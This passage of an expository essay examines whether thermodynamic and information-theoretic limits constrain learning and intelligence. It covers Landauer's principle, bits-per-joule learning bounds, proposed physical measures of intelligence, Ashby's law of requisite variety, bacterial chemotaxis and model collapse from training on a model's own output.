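Engineers have built small circuits on this principle since the 1990s. In 2021 a team at Yokohama National University demonstrated a simple microprocessor whose superconducting circuits switch gradually in a similar way, although its logic as a whole was not reversible. By 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing had made test chips in ordinary silicon, designed to recover part of the energy they use. This work is at an early stage, and because reversible circuits switch slowly, a reversible chip needs more of them to do the same work in the same time. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore treats Landauer's limit as a barrier for conventional chips that reversible ones could conceivably pass.

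### Paying without energy

Even erasing a bit does not have to use energy. In 2011 Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett analysed a memory whose two states have the same energy, in contact with a reservoir of spinning particles whose states also all have the same energy. At the start, more of the spins point one way than the other. Erasing the bit moves its entropy into the spins and leaves them less aligned. This requires angular momentum, which is conserved just as energy is, but no heat has to flow.

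The second law still holds, because the total entropy does not fall. Bennett also notes that a computer can export entropy by disordering something in its surroundings without heating it. The $kT \ln 2$ figure applies when the surroundings take up the entropy as heat, as they do in nearly every practical machine. Aligned spins are a form of blank memory, and each spin with two possible directions can take up at most one bit. Once the spins were fully disordered, the computer would need to replace or realign them. Realigning them would take at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy per spin if the entropy were released as heat.

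## Does the energy cost of computing limit learning and intelligence?

Landauer's principle applies equally to a bit from random noise and a bit from a physics textbook. A theory that connects energy with learning has to distinguish information that helps a system predict or control its surroundings from information that doesn't. Physicists have proved several results of this kind since 2012, and others have used them to define intelligence as a physical quantity. The formulas mostly concern efficiency, such as the number of bits a system can learn per joule. Whether a limit on efficiency also limits how intelligent a system can become is a separate question.

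### Memory that predicts nothing

In *The thermodynamics of prediction*, Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012) considered any system that responds to a changing signal, such as a protein whose shape depends on the chemicals around it. The system's state $s_t$ carries some information about the current signal $x_t$, and the mutual information between them is the system's memory, $I_{\text{mem}}$. The mutual information between $s_t$ and the next signal, $x_{t+1}$, is its predictive power, $I_{\text{pred}}$. The difference between the two is information that no longer helps, which they call "nostalgia". They proved that the average work lost when the signal changes is

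$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT \ln 2 \,(I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}})$$

with both kinds of information in bits.

Suppose a particle can sit in either of two wells, and a signal determines which well is lower. The particle settles into the lower well 90 percent of the time, so its memory is 0.53 bits. The signal then has a 10 percent chance of switching, which leaves the particle in the lower well only 82 percent of the time, so its predictive power is 0.32 bits. The nostalgia is the difference, 0.21 bits, and the system loses about $0.15\,kT$ of work at each step as a result. It loses another $0.03\,kT$ as the particle settles again, so nostalgia accounts for most of the dissipation.

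All 0.53 bits of memory would be nostalgia if a new coin toss set the signal at every step, whereas a signal that never switched would produce no nostalgia and no loss.

*Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) found that nostalgia closely matches the total dissipation when the system settles quickly and the signal affects it strongly. When the signal affects the system only weakly, nostalgia can be a much smaller share of the total.

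The formula gives no minimum energy for prediction itself, because predictive memory adds nothing to the loss, however much of it a system has. A system that registers nothing, such as a stone, also has no nostalgia (memory that does not help predict the signal). Still and colleagues assumed that the system does not influence the signal, so the formula does not cover agents that act on their surroundings.

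### The entropy that learning produces

In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, Goldt and Seifert (2016) derived a limit on learning. They modelled a neuron that has to learn the right yes-or-no response to each of a set of input patterns. The strengths of its connections, called weights, jiggle with heat like a particle in water, while a learning rule pushes them towards values that make the right responses more likely. The amount learned, $I$, is the mutual information between the right responses and the neuron's own, added up over the patterns. They proved that

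$$I \leq \frac{\Delta S + Q/T}{k \ln 2}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the increase in the entropy of the weights and $Q$ is the heat they release. The top of the fraction is the total entropy that learning produces.

The simplest case is a neuron with one weight and one pattern. Suppose the learning rule pulls the weight three times as far as heat typically moves it. The neuron then responds correctly about 93 percent of the time, so it has learned 0.63 bits. If the rule applies the whole pull at once, this produces about 7.5 bits of entropy, so learning is 8 percent efficient. If the pull builds up very slowly, almost no heat is released, but the weight's own entropy still rises by about 1 bit because the weight can now be in either of two places, depending on the right answer. Learning is then 64 percent efficient.

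The right responses in this model are random and unrelated, so the neuron can only memorise them, and nothing it learns would help with a new pattern. The proof also leaves out learning rules with feedback, in which the neuron's own responses affect how its weights change. Engineers usually train neural networks by correcting errors in their responses, so the proof does not directly cover today's AI systems.

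### Bits learned per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi built a measure of learning efficiency on this inequality. Let $Z$ be the facts about an environment that a learner could discover, such as the layout of a maze, and let $W$ be the learner's internal state. The amount learned, which they call epiplexity, is the information about $Z$ in the final state that was not already in the initial state. Epiplexity also has a version for observers with limited computing power. Learning efficiency is epiplexity divided by the energy used, in bits per joule. If a robot uses 100 joules to find out which of 1,024 equally likely mazes it is in, it learns 10 bits, at an efficiency of 0.1 bits per joule.

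A learner finds out about $Z$ only through data, so it cannot gain more information about $Z$ than about the data. The limit on learning from data therefore also limits learning about the environment. If the learner keeps reusing the same memory, the memory's entropy stays the same on average, so $\Delta S = 0$ and only the heat remains:

$$\frac{\text{bits learned}}{Q} \leq \frac{1}{kT \ln 2}$$

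At room temperature, this is about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi call it a closed-cycle bound because the learner ends each round with its memory ready for the next.

Their second measure, control capacity per joule, divides an agent's empowerment by the expected energy of its actions. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information the agent could create between its actions and what its sensors later detect. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment. If waiting is counted as using no energy, changes that would have happened anyway can look like control that took no energy, so they recommend including the energy the agent uses while idle.

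They suggest that $1/(kT \ln 2)$ is a natural benchmark for control as well, and that learning and control share a single heat budget. They present both ideas as rough guides, and neither is as well supported as the bound on learning.

Takahashi and Hayashi compared two small language models trained on the same text, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, which have about 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model predicts a standard test text better, so it needs only 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. Over a billion tokens, this saves about $4.5 \times 10^8$ bits. They estimate that training took $7.3 \times 10^9$ joules for the larger model and $2.9 \times 10^9$ for the smaller, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

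That figure depends heavily on the choice of a billion tokens. With a trillion, the same two models would save 100 bits per joule, although neither would have learned anything more. The closed-cycle bound therefore does not apply to bits saved on a test. A fairer comparison uses the model's storage. At 16 bits per parameter, Pythia 1B can hold at most $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ bits, so its training stored no more than about 2 bits per joule, some 20 orders of magnitude below the bound.

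Language models gain less from each extra joule as the amount of training computation, $C$, grows. If the number of bits needed per token approaches a minimum, with the excess falling as $C^{-\alpha}$, the gain from a little more computation falls as $C^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a model trained with ten times the computation gains about one thirteenth as much from each further joule. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute these diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering, because the hardware is so far from the thermodynamic limit.

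### Learning with almost no heat

The closed-cycle bound depends on the learner reusing its memory. Takahashi and Hayashi show how much this matters with a proof based on their example of copying data into blank memory.

Let $Z$ be a string of $n$ bits that describes the environment, and let the learner's memory $M$ start as $n$ zeros. The learner flips each bit of $M$ wherever the matching bit of $Z$ is 1. In symbols, the operation is

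$$(Z, M) \rightarrow (Z, M \oplus Z)$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. If $Z$ is 101 and $M$ is 000, $M$ becomes 101.

$M$ always starts as zeros, so it contains no information about $Z$. It ends as a perfect copy of $Z$, so their mutual information equals the entropy of $Z$. Repeating the operation turns $M$ back into zeros, so no information is lost and Landauer's principle requires no heat. A slow enough machine could therefore keep the heat below any chosen amount, and there would be no upper limit on the bits learned per joule of heat.

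This doesn't contradict Goldt and Seifert's inequality. The memory began in a known state and ended in one that depends on $Z$, so if $Z$ is random, the memory's entropy rose by $n$ bits. The $\Delta S$ term alone allows the learner to gain $n$ bits. The closed-cycle bound sets that term to zero, which is wrong for a memory that started blank and ended full.

The blank memory must first be prepared, however. Takahashi and Hayashi describe this problem by drawing a boundary around the system and counting the energy within it. If blank memory crosses the boundary without being counted, the learner appears to learn without using energy. Closing the boundary means including the energy needed to make the memory blank again. The learner could restore the zeros without producing heat by repeating the operation, but it would lose what it had learned. If it has to clear old knowledge after the environment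 has changed and $Z$ is no longer available, it must erase the old bits, and the limit of $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule applies again.

The bound therefore concerns learners that have to overwrite what they know, and is less relevant to those that can keep adding memory. Blank memory also takes very little energy to make, since clearing a terabyte of random data at room temperature needs only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ joules in principle.

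### Fagan's theory: work per unit of information

Peter Fagan defines intelligence by its effects on the world. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) proposes the measure

$$\chi = \frac{W}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

Here $W$ is the goal-directed work that results from the agent's actions, including effects far downstream, minus the work that would have occurred if the agent had stayed passive. $I_{\text{irr}}$ is the information the agent processes irreversibly, for example by overwriting a memory. Fagan measures it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

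To relate this information to energy, Fagan generalises Landauer's principle. When a system merges several states into one, the minimum energy is

$$E_{\min} = -\mathcal{F}\alpha \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the system was in state $i$. The other two quantities depend on how entropy leaves the system. If it leaves as heat, $\alpha$ is Boltzmann's constant and $\mathcal{F}$ is the temperature. Merging two equally likely states then requires $kT \ln 2$, as Landauer said. If entropy leaves through angular momentum, $\alpha$ is $\hbar$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is an angular frequency. When several routes are involved, their contributions add up.

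Fagan derives this bound for systems that have stable states separated by barriers and that change slowly enough to settle within each state. The bound agrees with well-tested physics for heat, but the case of angular momentum is less clear, because Fagan's formula uses a fixed $\hbar$ for each nat, whereas in Vaccaro and Barnett's analysis the angular momentum needed depends on how well the reservoir's spins are aligned.

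The formula for $\chi$ is a definition, so no derivation could show that it measures intelligence. Fagan also explores the idea that gravity arises from the same limits on information and recovers Einstein's equations in a special case. He calls this part a hypothesis, and the definition of $\chi$ does not depend on it.

As a measure of intelligence, $\chi$ has the strange consequence that a simple timer can score far higher than an engineer. Suppose the goal is to demolish a building, and a timer that erases one bit sets off a tonne of TNT. The explosion releases about $4 \times 10^9$ joules, so the timer scores about $6 \times 10^9$ joules per nat. An engineer who studies the building for a week before setting off the same charge scores much lower, because the engineer irreversibly processes far more information.

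$\chi$ can also grow without limit as $I_{\text{irr}}$ approaches zero. The generalised Landauer bound gives the least energy needed to process a nat, but does not limit how much work that nat can lead to. Fagan leaves $\chi$ undefined when $I_{\text{irr}}$ is exactly zero, arguing that a fully reversible agent could have no lasting effect on the world.

### Perrier's watts per intelligence

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) defines a system's intelligence score $I$ as a weighted sum of its results on a finite list of tasks. This is a practical version of Legg and Hutter's $\Upsilon$. Dividing the system's power by $I$ gives its watts per unit of intelligence.

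To find a minimum, Perrier assumes that $I \leq \alpha N$, where $N$ is the number of irreversible bit operations and $\alpha$ is a constant (unrelated to Fagan's). If the hardware uses $F$ times Landauer's minimum for each operation and the task lasts for a time $\tau$, then

$$\frac{\text{power}}{I} \geq \frac{F\,kT \ln 2}{\alpha \tau}$$

Everything here except the assumption is simple arithmetic. Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that planning involves comparing possible futures and discarding most of them, which is irreversible. But a reversible computer using Bennett's method could compare the same futures without erasing the ones it rejects. Nobody has derived a value for $\alpha$.

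*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) shows how much $\alpha$ can vary. It considers a family of logic puzzles with 100 yes-or-no variables. Every puzzle has the same 1,024 solutions, which follow a simple algebraic pattern. A solver that doesn't know the pattern has to try all $2^{100}$ combinations. On a chip that uses a billion times Landauer's minimum, this takes about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ joules, or roughly 12 days of the world's electricity. A solver that knows the pattern only has to go through the 1,024 solutions, which takes about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ joules on the same chip.

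Both solvers use the same energy per operation and find the same answers. The second solver's $\alpha$ is about $10^{27}$ times higher because it uses information about the puzzles.

That knowledge takes very little energy to acquire. With five example solutions to learn from, Perrier puts the minimum at about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ joules on the same chip. With 11 suitable examples the minimum falls to zero, because the examples already determine the pattern.

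Perrier proves a limit on how much a solver can speed up its search, in a model where solvers search through possible programs. Apart from a constant, the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the number of bits the solver contains about the structure of the task. To speed up a search by a factor of $2^{90}$, a solver therefore needs about 90 relevant bits. At Landauer's minimum, erasing 90 bits at room temperature takes less than $3 \times 10^{-19}$ joules.

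### Chattopadhyay's scale of unlikely outcomes

Ishanu Chattopadhyay measures how much a system raises the chance of outcomes that are unlikely but valid. In *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, Chattopadhyay (2026) takes a set of such outcomes that would occur with a small probability $\delta$ if the system did nothing. If the system raises this probability to $p$, its score is

$$\frac{p - \delta}{\delta}$$

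A passive gas scores 0. A system that always produces an outcome in the set ($p = 1$) scores almost exactly $1/\delta$, the highest possible score.

This apparent limit on intelligence depends on which set is chosen. For written language, Chattopadhyay starts from an estimate of $5 \times 10^{21}$ interpretable English sentences. He supposes that about $10^7$ of them are outstanding, counting 5,000 sentences in each of 2,000 great works. A random sentence would then be outstanding with a probability of $2 \times 10^{-15}$, so the maximum score is $5 \times 10^{14}$. If he had counted $10^8$ outstanding sentences, the maximum would be ten times lower.

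Expert human writers get the maximum score because Chattopadhyay assumes that they always succeed. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scores $6 \times 10^{13}$, an eighth as much, because its prose is slightly more predictable. Human prose has 0.77 bits of entropy per character and GPT-5's has 0.74, a difference that produces a factor of $2^3$ over 100 characters. But unpredictable text isn't necessarily good. If GPT-5's prose had measured 0.80 bits, the same method would have given it a success probability of 8, which is impossible because probabilities can't exceed 1.

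Maxwell's demon scores highest. A demon that lowers the entropy of a gas by $10^{-19}$ joules per kelvin scores about $10^{3146}$, before counting the energy needed to run it. This drop in entropy is so unlikely because it involves many molecules, but the demon can cause it by following a simple rule and observing the molecules very precisely.

### Does the information have to be useful?

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), Boris Djordjevic argues that any thermodynamic measure of intelligence must test whether information is useful, because a system can store a great deal of information that doesn't help it. He counts only information about the parts of the environment that matter for a system's survival or goals. He defines the efficiency of learning as the gain in useful information divided by the work dissipated, and measures capability separately, as the share of environments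 in which the system succeeds.

In Djordjevic's example, three agents each see two random bits per round for eight rounds. One bit determines the correct action and the other is irrelevant. The first agent learns the rule and stores only the relevant bit. The second memorises the correct action for every combination of the two bits, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. He then tests them in 1,000 environments with up to four irrelevant bits.

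| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Heat, in units of $kT \ln 2$ | Useful bits per unit of heat | Success in training | Success in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 100% | 100% |
| Memorises everything | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 | 100% | 54% |
| Stores noise | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The first two agents do equally well in training, but only the first copes with every new environment. The memoriser would rank highest if the agents were ranked by how much information they store. The heat figures are less informative because they follow from Djordjevic's assumption that each agent erases two or three bits per round.

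Djordjevic applies this criticism to three of the other proposals. Takahashi and Hayashi count learned structure whether or not it is useful, Fagan counts effects on the world, and Perrier counts test scores. Djordjevic's proposal differs less from Takahashi and Hayashi's than it appears to, because they let whoever designs the test choose $Z$, and that person could include only useful facts.

Physics does not determine what is useful. Djordjevic accepts that someone has to specify the goal, as in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a natural law here, because the same memory could be useful for one goal and useless for another without any difference in its energy or entropy.

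### From efficiency to a ceiling

It is tempting to reason that if each joule can buy only so many bits, and intelligence depends on bits, then physics must limit intelligence. Lawrence's argument against unlimited self-improvement has roughly this form. The closed-cycle bound does support the first part. For a learner that reuses its memory,

$$\text{bits learned} \leq 3.5 \times 10^{20} \times \text{joules of heat}$$

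at room temperature. But like any minimum cost, this sets no maximum unless something else limits the energy. A civilisation that used all the Sun's light in this way could learn up to about $10^{47}$ bits a second.

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) does claim to find a fixed limit. Li argues that an agent can make a change in its understanding only if the change takes no more than $B$ bits to describe, where

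$$B \approx \frac{P_{\max}\,\Delta t}{kT \ln 2}$$

and $P_{\max}$ is the agent's maximum power and $\Delta t$ the time available. Li calls $B$ the "Semantic Constant" and compares it to the speed of light. But an agent with twice the power has twice the $B$, whereas a spacecraft with a bigger engine faces the same speed of light as before. For a brain with 20 watts, $B$ is also about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits for each second of thought. Li introduces the limit as a postulate, and it treats every bit needed to describe a change as a bit that the agent must erase. A reversible computer can make a complicated change without erasing anything.

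The second step of the argument, from bits to intelligence, is weaker still. Perrier's two solvers find the same answers, but their energies differ by 27 orders of magnitude. Djordjevic's first two agents have the same amount of useful information, yet one succeeds almost twice as often in new environments. A system can also become more capable without taking in new information, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

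The most efficient system need not be the most capable one. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) studied how well a simple chemical sensor can predict a signal that rises and falls like a wave. The state of a sensor that follows the signal perfectly reveals only the signal's present level, which occurs once on the way up and once on the way down. A slower sensor lags behind, so its state also depends on the signal's past levels, which helps to distinguish a rising signal from a falling one. For some prediction times, the slower sensor predicts better, although it dissipates more energy.

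Energy could still limit intelligence in a system with fixed power, a fixed amount of memory and a fixed way of turning bits into results. Many real machines are roughly like this over short periods. In Perrier's terms, a system with energy $E$ would then have

$$I \leq \frac{\alpha E}{F\,kT \ln 2}$$

This would be a law of nature only if $\alpha$ had a maximum, the most intelligence any system could get from one irreversible operation. Thermodynamics does not set this maximum. The puzzle example suggests that $\alpha$ depends mainly on what a system already knows about its task, so any limit on $\alpha$ would have to come from a theory of information.

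## Can an agent achieve more than the information it receives allows?

The oldest proposed limit on intelligence from information theory comes from the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. In the 1950s he described intelligence as the power to select well, as a chess player selects one move from the legal ones. He argued that no brain or machine can select better than its information allows. Later theorems make parts of this claim exact. Computation complicates the claim, because programs such as AlphaZero became far more capable without taking in new information from outside.

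### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, pointed out that producing answers is easy. The equation $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$ has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 signs, picking out the equation takes about 73 bits. Ashby calculated that if you read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as 0s and 1s, the molecules in each cubic centimetre produce this equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce each false equation of the same length just as often, so mathematicians contribute by selecting the true ones.

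Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the same year, applies this idea to control. Suppose a disturbance can take $D$ different values and a regulator has $R$ possible responses. If no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of different outcomes, $O$, satisfies

$$\log_2 O \geq \log_2 D - \log_2 R$$

If the weather can push a greenhouse off its target temperature by 12 different amounts, and the heater has only four settings, the greenhouse will end up at one of at least three temperatures. Twelve settings could be enough to keep it on target, but only if the heater's controller receives information about what the weather has done. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby linked his law of requisite variety to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on how much noise a correction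 channel can remove from a message.

The condition about single responses matters because one response can work against many threats. A tortoise's shell protects it against many kinds of attack, so the tortoise doesn't need to know which one is coming.

Ashby extended the argument to minds in a 1961 paper, *What is an intelligent machine?* He thought people could make machines as intelligent as they pleased, but wrote of both humans and machines that "their intelligence cannot exceed their powers of receiving and processing information". He argued that, without information, nothing can select better than chance.

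A machine can still select more than its designer did. In Ashby's example, someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to call Green, which is a one-bit choice. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The extra bits come from the directory, which already links names to numbers. In much of what looks like amplified intelligence, a small choice similarly draws on a large store of information that somebody gathered earlier.

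### What one bit of feedback can do

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a more general version of Ashby's law. (This is the same Seth Lloyd who imagined the ultimate laptop.) They compared a controller that observes a system before acting with one that acts blindly. Let $X$ be the system's state beforehand, $X'$ its state afterwards and $C$ the controller's choice of action. Then

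$$H(X) - H(X') \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy the controller removes from the system. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most that any blind controller could remove with the same set of actions, and $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's choice. Each bit of information therefore allows the controller to remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind controller could.

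A dial with eight equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 7, has 3 bits of entropy. The controller can turn the dial by any number of places, but it sees only one bit: whether the dial is in the lower half (0 to 3) or the upper half (4 to 7). Turning the dial blindly only relabels the positions, so $\Delta H_{\text{blind}} = 0$. With its one bit, the controller can turn the dial back four places whenever the dial is in the upper half. The dial then ends in one of four equally likely positions, with 2 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 1 bit, the most the theorem allows.

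If the sensor reports the wrong half one time in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The dial ends up with 2.47 bits, so the controller again removes as much entropy as it can.

Suppose each action also pushes the dial from any odd position to the even one just below it. A blind controller can remove 1 bit, because every action merges the positions in pairs. A controller that sees which half the dial is in can leave it at either 0 or 2, with 1 bit of entropy. It removes 2 bits, one by merging positions and one by using what it saw.

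The proof, as Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, present it, rests on one observation. Once a controller has read its sensor, it is in the same position as a blind controller that started with less uncertainty. Its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ of what remains, so

$$H(X') \geq H(X'|C) \geq H(X|C) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$$

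where $H(X|C)$ is the average entropy left in $X$ once $C$ is known. The drop from $H(X)$ to $H(X|C)$ is the mutual information, which gives the theorem.

A controller needs a steady supply of information just to keep some systems in place. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow. If they double at every step, the controller must gain at least one bit per step to stop the system from drifting away.

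An agent can receive information and still fail to use it well. Suppose a sensor's random errors are typically as large as the deviations it measures, and both follow a bell curve. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the deviation. A controller that corrects by the full reading gains nothing, because it replaces the deviation with a sensor error that is typically just as large. A controller that corrects by half the reading halves the variance, which reduces uncertainty about the deviation by the full half bit.

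The theorem assumes nothing about what the controller is made of. Kawabata's *Information Theoretical Approach to Control of Quantum Mechanical Systems* derives the same bound for quantum systems. *Do-Divergence* gives a related bound for Maxwell's demon, which needs at least $n$ bits of information to sort $n$ molecules onto one side of a box. This agrees with Szilard's engine, which can extract at most $kT \ln 2$ of work per bit.

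### When success means something other than order

Entropy measures how narrowly a controller confines a system, not whether the result is good. For example, a driver who always hits the same wall leaves very little uncertainty about where the car will be. For other measures of success, the one-to-one relation between bits of information received and bits of improvement often fails to hold.

It can even fail for entropy if the comparison is changed slightly. In the theorem, the blind controller gets to choose the most favourable starting conditions, and *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, shows why this is necessary. Suppose the controller must name the dial's position. If it is right, the dial goes to 0, and if it is wrong, the dial jumps at random to one of the other seven positions. The dial starts at either 3 or 5 with equal probability. A controller that sees the starting position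 always leaves the dial at 0, with no entropy. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and leaves the dial with 2.4 bits of entropy. One bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by 2.4 bits, and on a dial with a million positions it would lower it by 11. The theorem still holds because a blind controller could also leave the dial at 0 every time if the starting position were certain.

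In an example from the same tutorial, a controller sees four bits of a five-bit string and guesses the whole string. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. The controller removes only 2.17 bits of entropy, although the theorem would permit 5.

A bit of information has no fixed value in payoffs. One bit identifying which of two wires will disarm a bomb could save any number of lives. Gambling is an exception. In 1956 John Kelly showed that, at fair odds, information can make a gambler's money grow in the long run by at most a factor of $2^I$ per bet, where $I$ is the mutual information in bits. If rain and sunshine are equally likely and a forecast is right nine times in ten, the money can grow by up to 44 percent per bet. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg also extended Touchette and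 Lloyd's analysis to a broader family of costs.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that each bit an agent observes lets it do at most one more bit of optimisation. He imagined giving the agent a random goal, and measured optimisation by the mutual information between that goal and the outcome. For example, an agent that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request scores 3 bits.

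A counterexample disproved this. In it, a machine copies a million-bit message into the world only if the user also enters the right 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess the password succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. An agent that has seen the password controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of optimisation.

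The million bits in the outcome come from the agent's existing goal, and the password only removes an obstacle. Someone also had to build the machine, and the agent has to know how it works. Still, the example rules out the simplest reading of Ashby's claim, that an agent's effect on the world is at most as large as the information it observes. Similarly, someone who knows a bank password or a launch code can have a large effect with little information.

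### How well bacteria use a hundredth of a bit

For at least one organism, the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, researchers have measured both the information it receives and what it achieves. The bacterium swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It moves towards food by tumbling less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising.

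In 2021, Henry Mattingly and colleagues derived the maximum average speed at which a cell could climb such a gradient, given the rate at which it acquires information. In shallow gradients, this maximum is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so a cell needs four times the information to climb twice as fast.

Mattingly and colleagues then measured both quantities. They tracked swimming cells to find their climbing speed. To find the information rate, they held other cells in place and used fluorescent proteins to record how strongly the signalling pathway responded to small changes in the chemical, and how much it fluctuated on its own. In shallow gradients, the cells acquired about a hundredth of a bit per second. When a cell either tumbles or keeps swimming, it therefore has far less than the one bit needed to distinguish the right direction from the wrong one. Even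 so, the cells climbed at speeds within a factor of two of the theoretical maximum.

This is good evidence that information can limit what a real organism achieves, and that evolution can bring an organism close to such a limit. However, this limit comes from the bacterium's own sensory pathway. In later experiments, the same group found that the cells capture only about one percent of the information carried by the molecules that reach them, and lose the rest to noise inside the cell. A bacterium with a less noisy pathway could climb faster without breaking any law of physics.

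### Processing cannot add information about the world

These results concern a single round of observing and acting. An AI that improves itself would process the same information many times over, and information theory limits what it can gain by doing so. Suppose that some fact $Z$ affects the data $X$, and that a learner's internal state $W$ depends on $Z$ only through those data. The data processing inequality then says that

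$$I(Z;W) \leq I(Z;X)$$

A learner cannot know more about a fact than its data contain. A forecast that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits about whether it will rain. If you mishear one forecast in ten, what you heard is right 82 percent of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. Thinking about what you heard cannot raise that number. The limit Takahashi and Hayashi set on bits learned per joule relies on this inequality.

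Algorithmic information leads to a similar result without any probabilities. A string's algorithmic information, $K$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. A billion digits of $\pi$ contain very little, because a short program can calculate them. Now let a program run in a closed computer with no input and no source of randomness. Anyone who knows its initial state $s_0$ and the number of steps $t$ can work out its current state $s_t$ by running it again, so

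$$K(s_t) \leq K(s_0) + \log_2 t + \text{a small term}$$

After $10^{120}$ steps, Lloyd's total for the whole history of the universe, the program's algorithmic information could have grown by only a little over 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text, even if it had rewritten itself completely many times.

### Powerful predictors have to be complex

In 2006 Shane Legg proved that a powerful predictor must contain a lot of algorithmic information. He considered programs that try to predict each bit of a sequence from the bits before it. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. According to his theorem, a program that can learn every computable sequence with up to $n$ bits of algorithmic information must contain roughly $n$ bits itself.

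The proof constructs an infinite sequence of bits that a given predictor always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the bits before it. A program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each prediction. So for every predictor, there is a sequence of about the same complexity that it never learns to predict.

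Together with the slow growth of $K$, this means that a closed program can never turn itself into one that learns every sequence up to a complexity much greater than its own initial complexity. It is less clear how much this limits self-improvement in practice, because the theorem requires success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those built to defeat the predictor. Generating such a sequence takes at least as much computation as the predictor uses, so a fast and powerful predictor may seldom encounter one. The complexity the theorem requires of a predictor is also easy to reach, at least in terms of storage, since a one-gigabyte program can contain $8 \times 10^9$ bits.

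In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a related limit for predictors that assign probabilities. They start from the fact that data never determine a prediction without some prior preference among explanations. Suppose an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and you learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ rules fit these data, including the one that leaves every number unchanged, and exactly one nineteenth of them turn 0 into 0. Experience with earlier rules doesn't help unless you already prefer some patterns across rules to others. Evolution needs an initial preference too. If the first creatures had computed functions chosen at random from all possible functions, with each equally likely, the survivors of one test would have done no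 better than chance on the next.

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore compare every predictor with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. In their version, the programs can also look up everything the observer already knows. A predictor gains one bit on the ideal each time it assigns twice the probability that the ideal does to what happens. They prove that, apart from a constant, a predictor can gain $b$ bits only if its code already contains at least $b$ bits of extra information about the data. They also prove that no short program can create such information. For example, a predictor that correctly predicts 20 future coin tosses must either have had the results built into it or have been lucky.

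No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the comparison allows it unlimited time. Unlimited time greatly changes what counts as new information. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### Training on one's own output

The mathematician Hector Zenil applied arguments of this kind to language models in a paper of January 2026. He modelled an AI that trains on a mixture of outside data and its own output, and proved that it degenerates in two ways as the share of outside data falls towards zero. It loses diversity, because rare things drop out of each finite sample and never come back. Its picture of the world also drifts at random, because nothing corrects it.

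A very simple model shows both effects. Suppose that it has to learn how often a coin lands heads, and starts with the right answer, 50 percent. It generates 100 tosses at that rate, counts the heads, and adopts the result as its new estimate. It then generates another 100 tosses at the new rate, and so on. If $p$ is the estimate, the spread $p(1-p)$ shrinks on average by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{1}{100}$$

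in each round, and halves after about 69 rounds. Sooner or later the model produces 100 heads or 100 tails, and from then on it can never produce anything else.

Zenil's result depends on the model learning from its own unfiltered output. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models avoided this collapse when synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it, even with no new outside data. A system can also check its output and learn only from what passes, though Zenil argues that training with an imperfect checker leads to a similar decline. He still thinks self-improvement is possible in some cases, and suggests that systems could sustain it by searching for programs that explain their data.

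### How self-play gets round the problem

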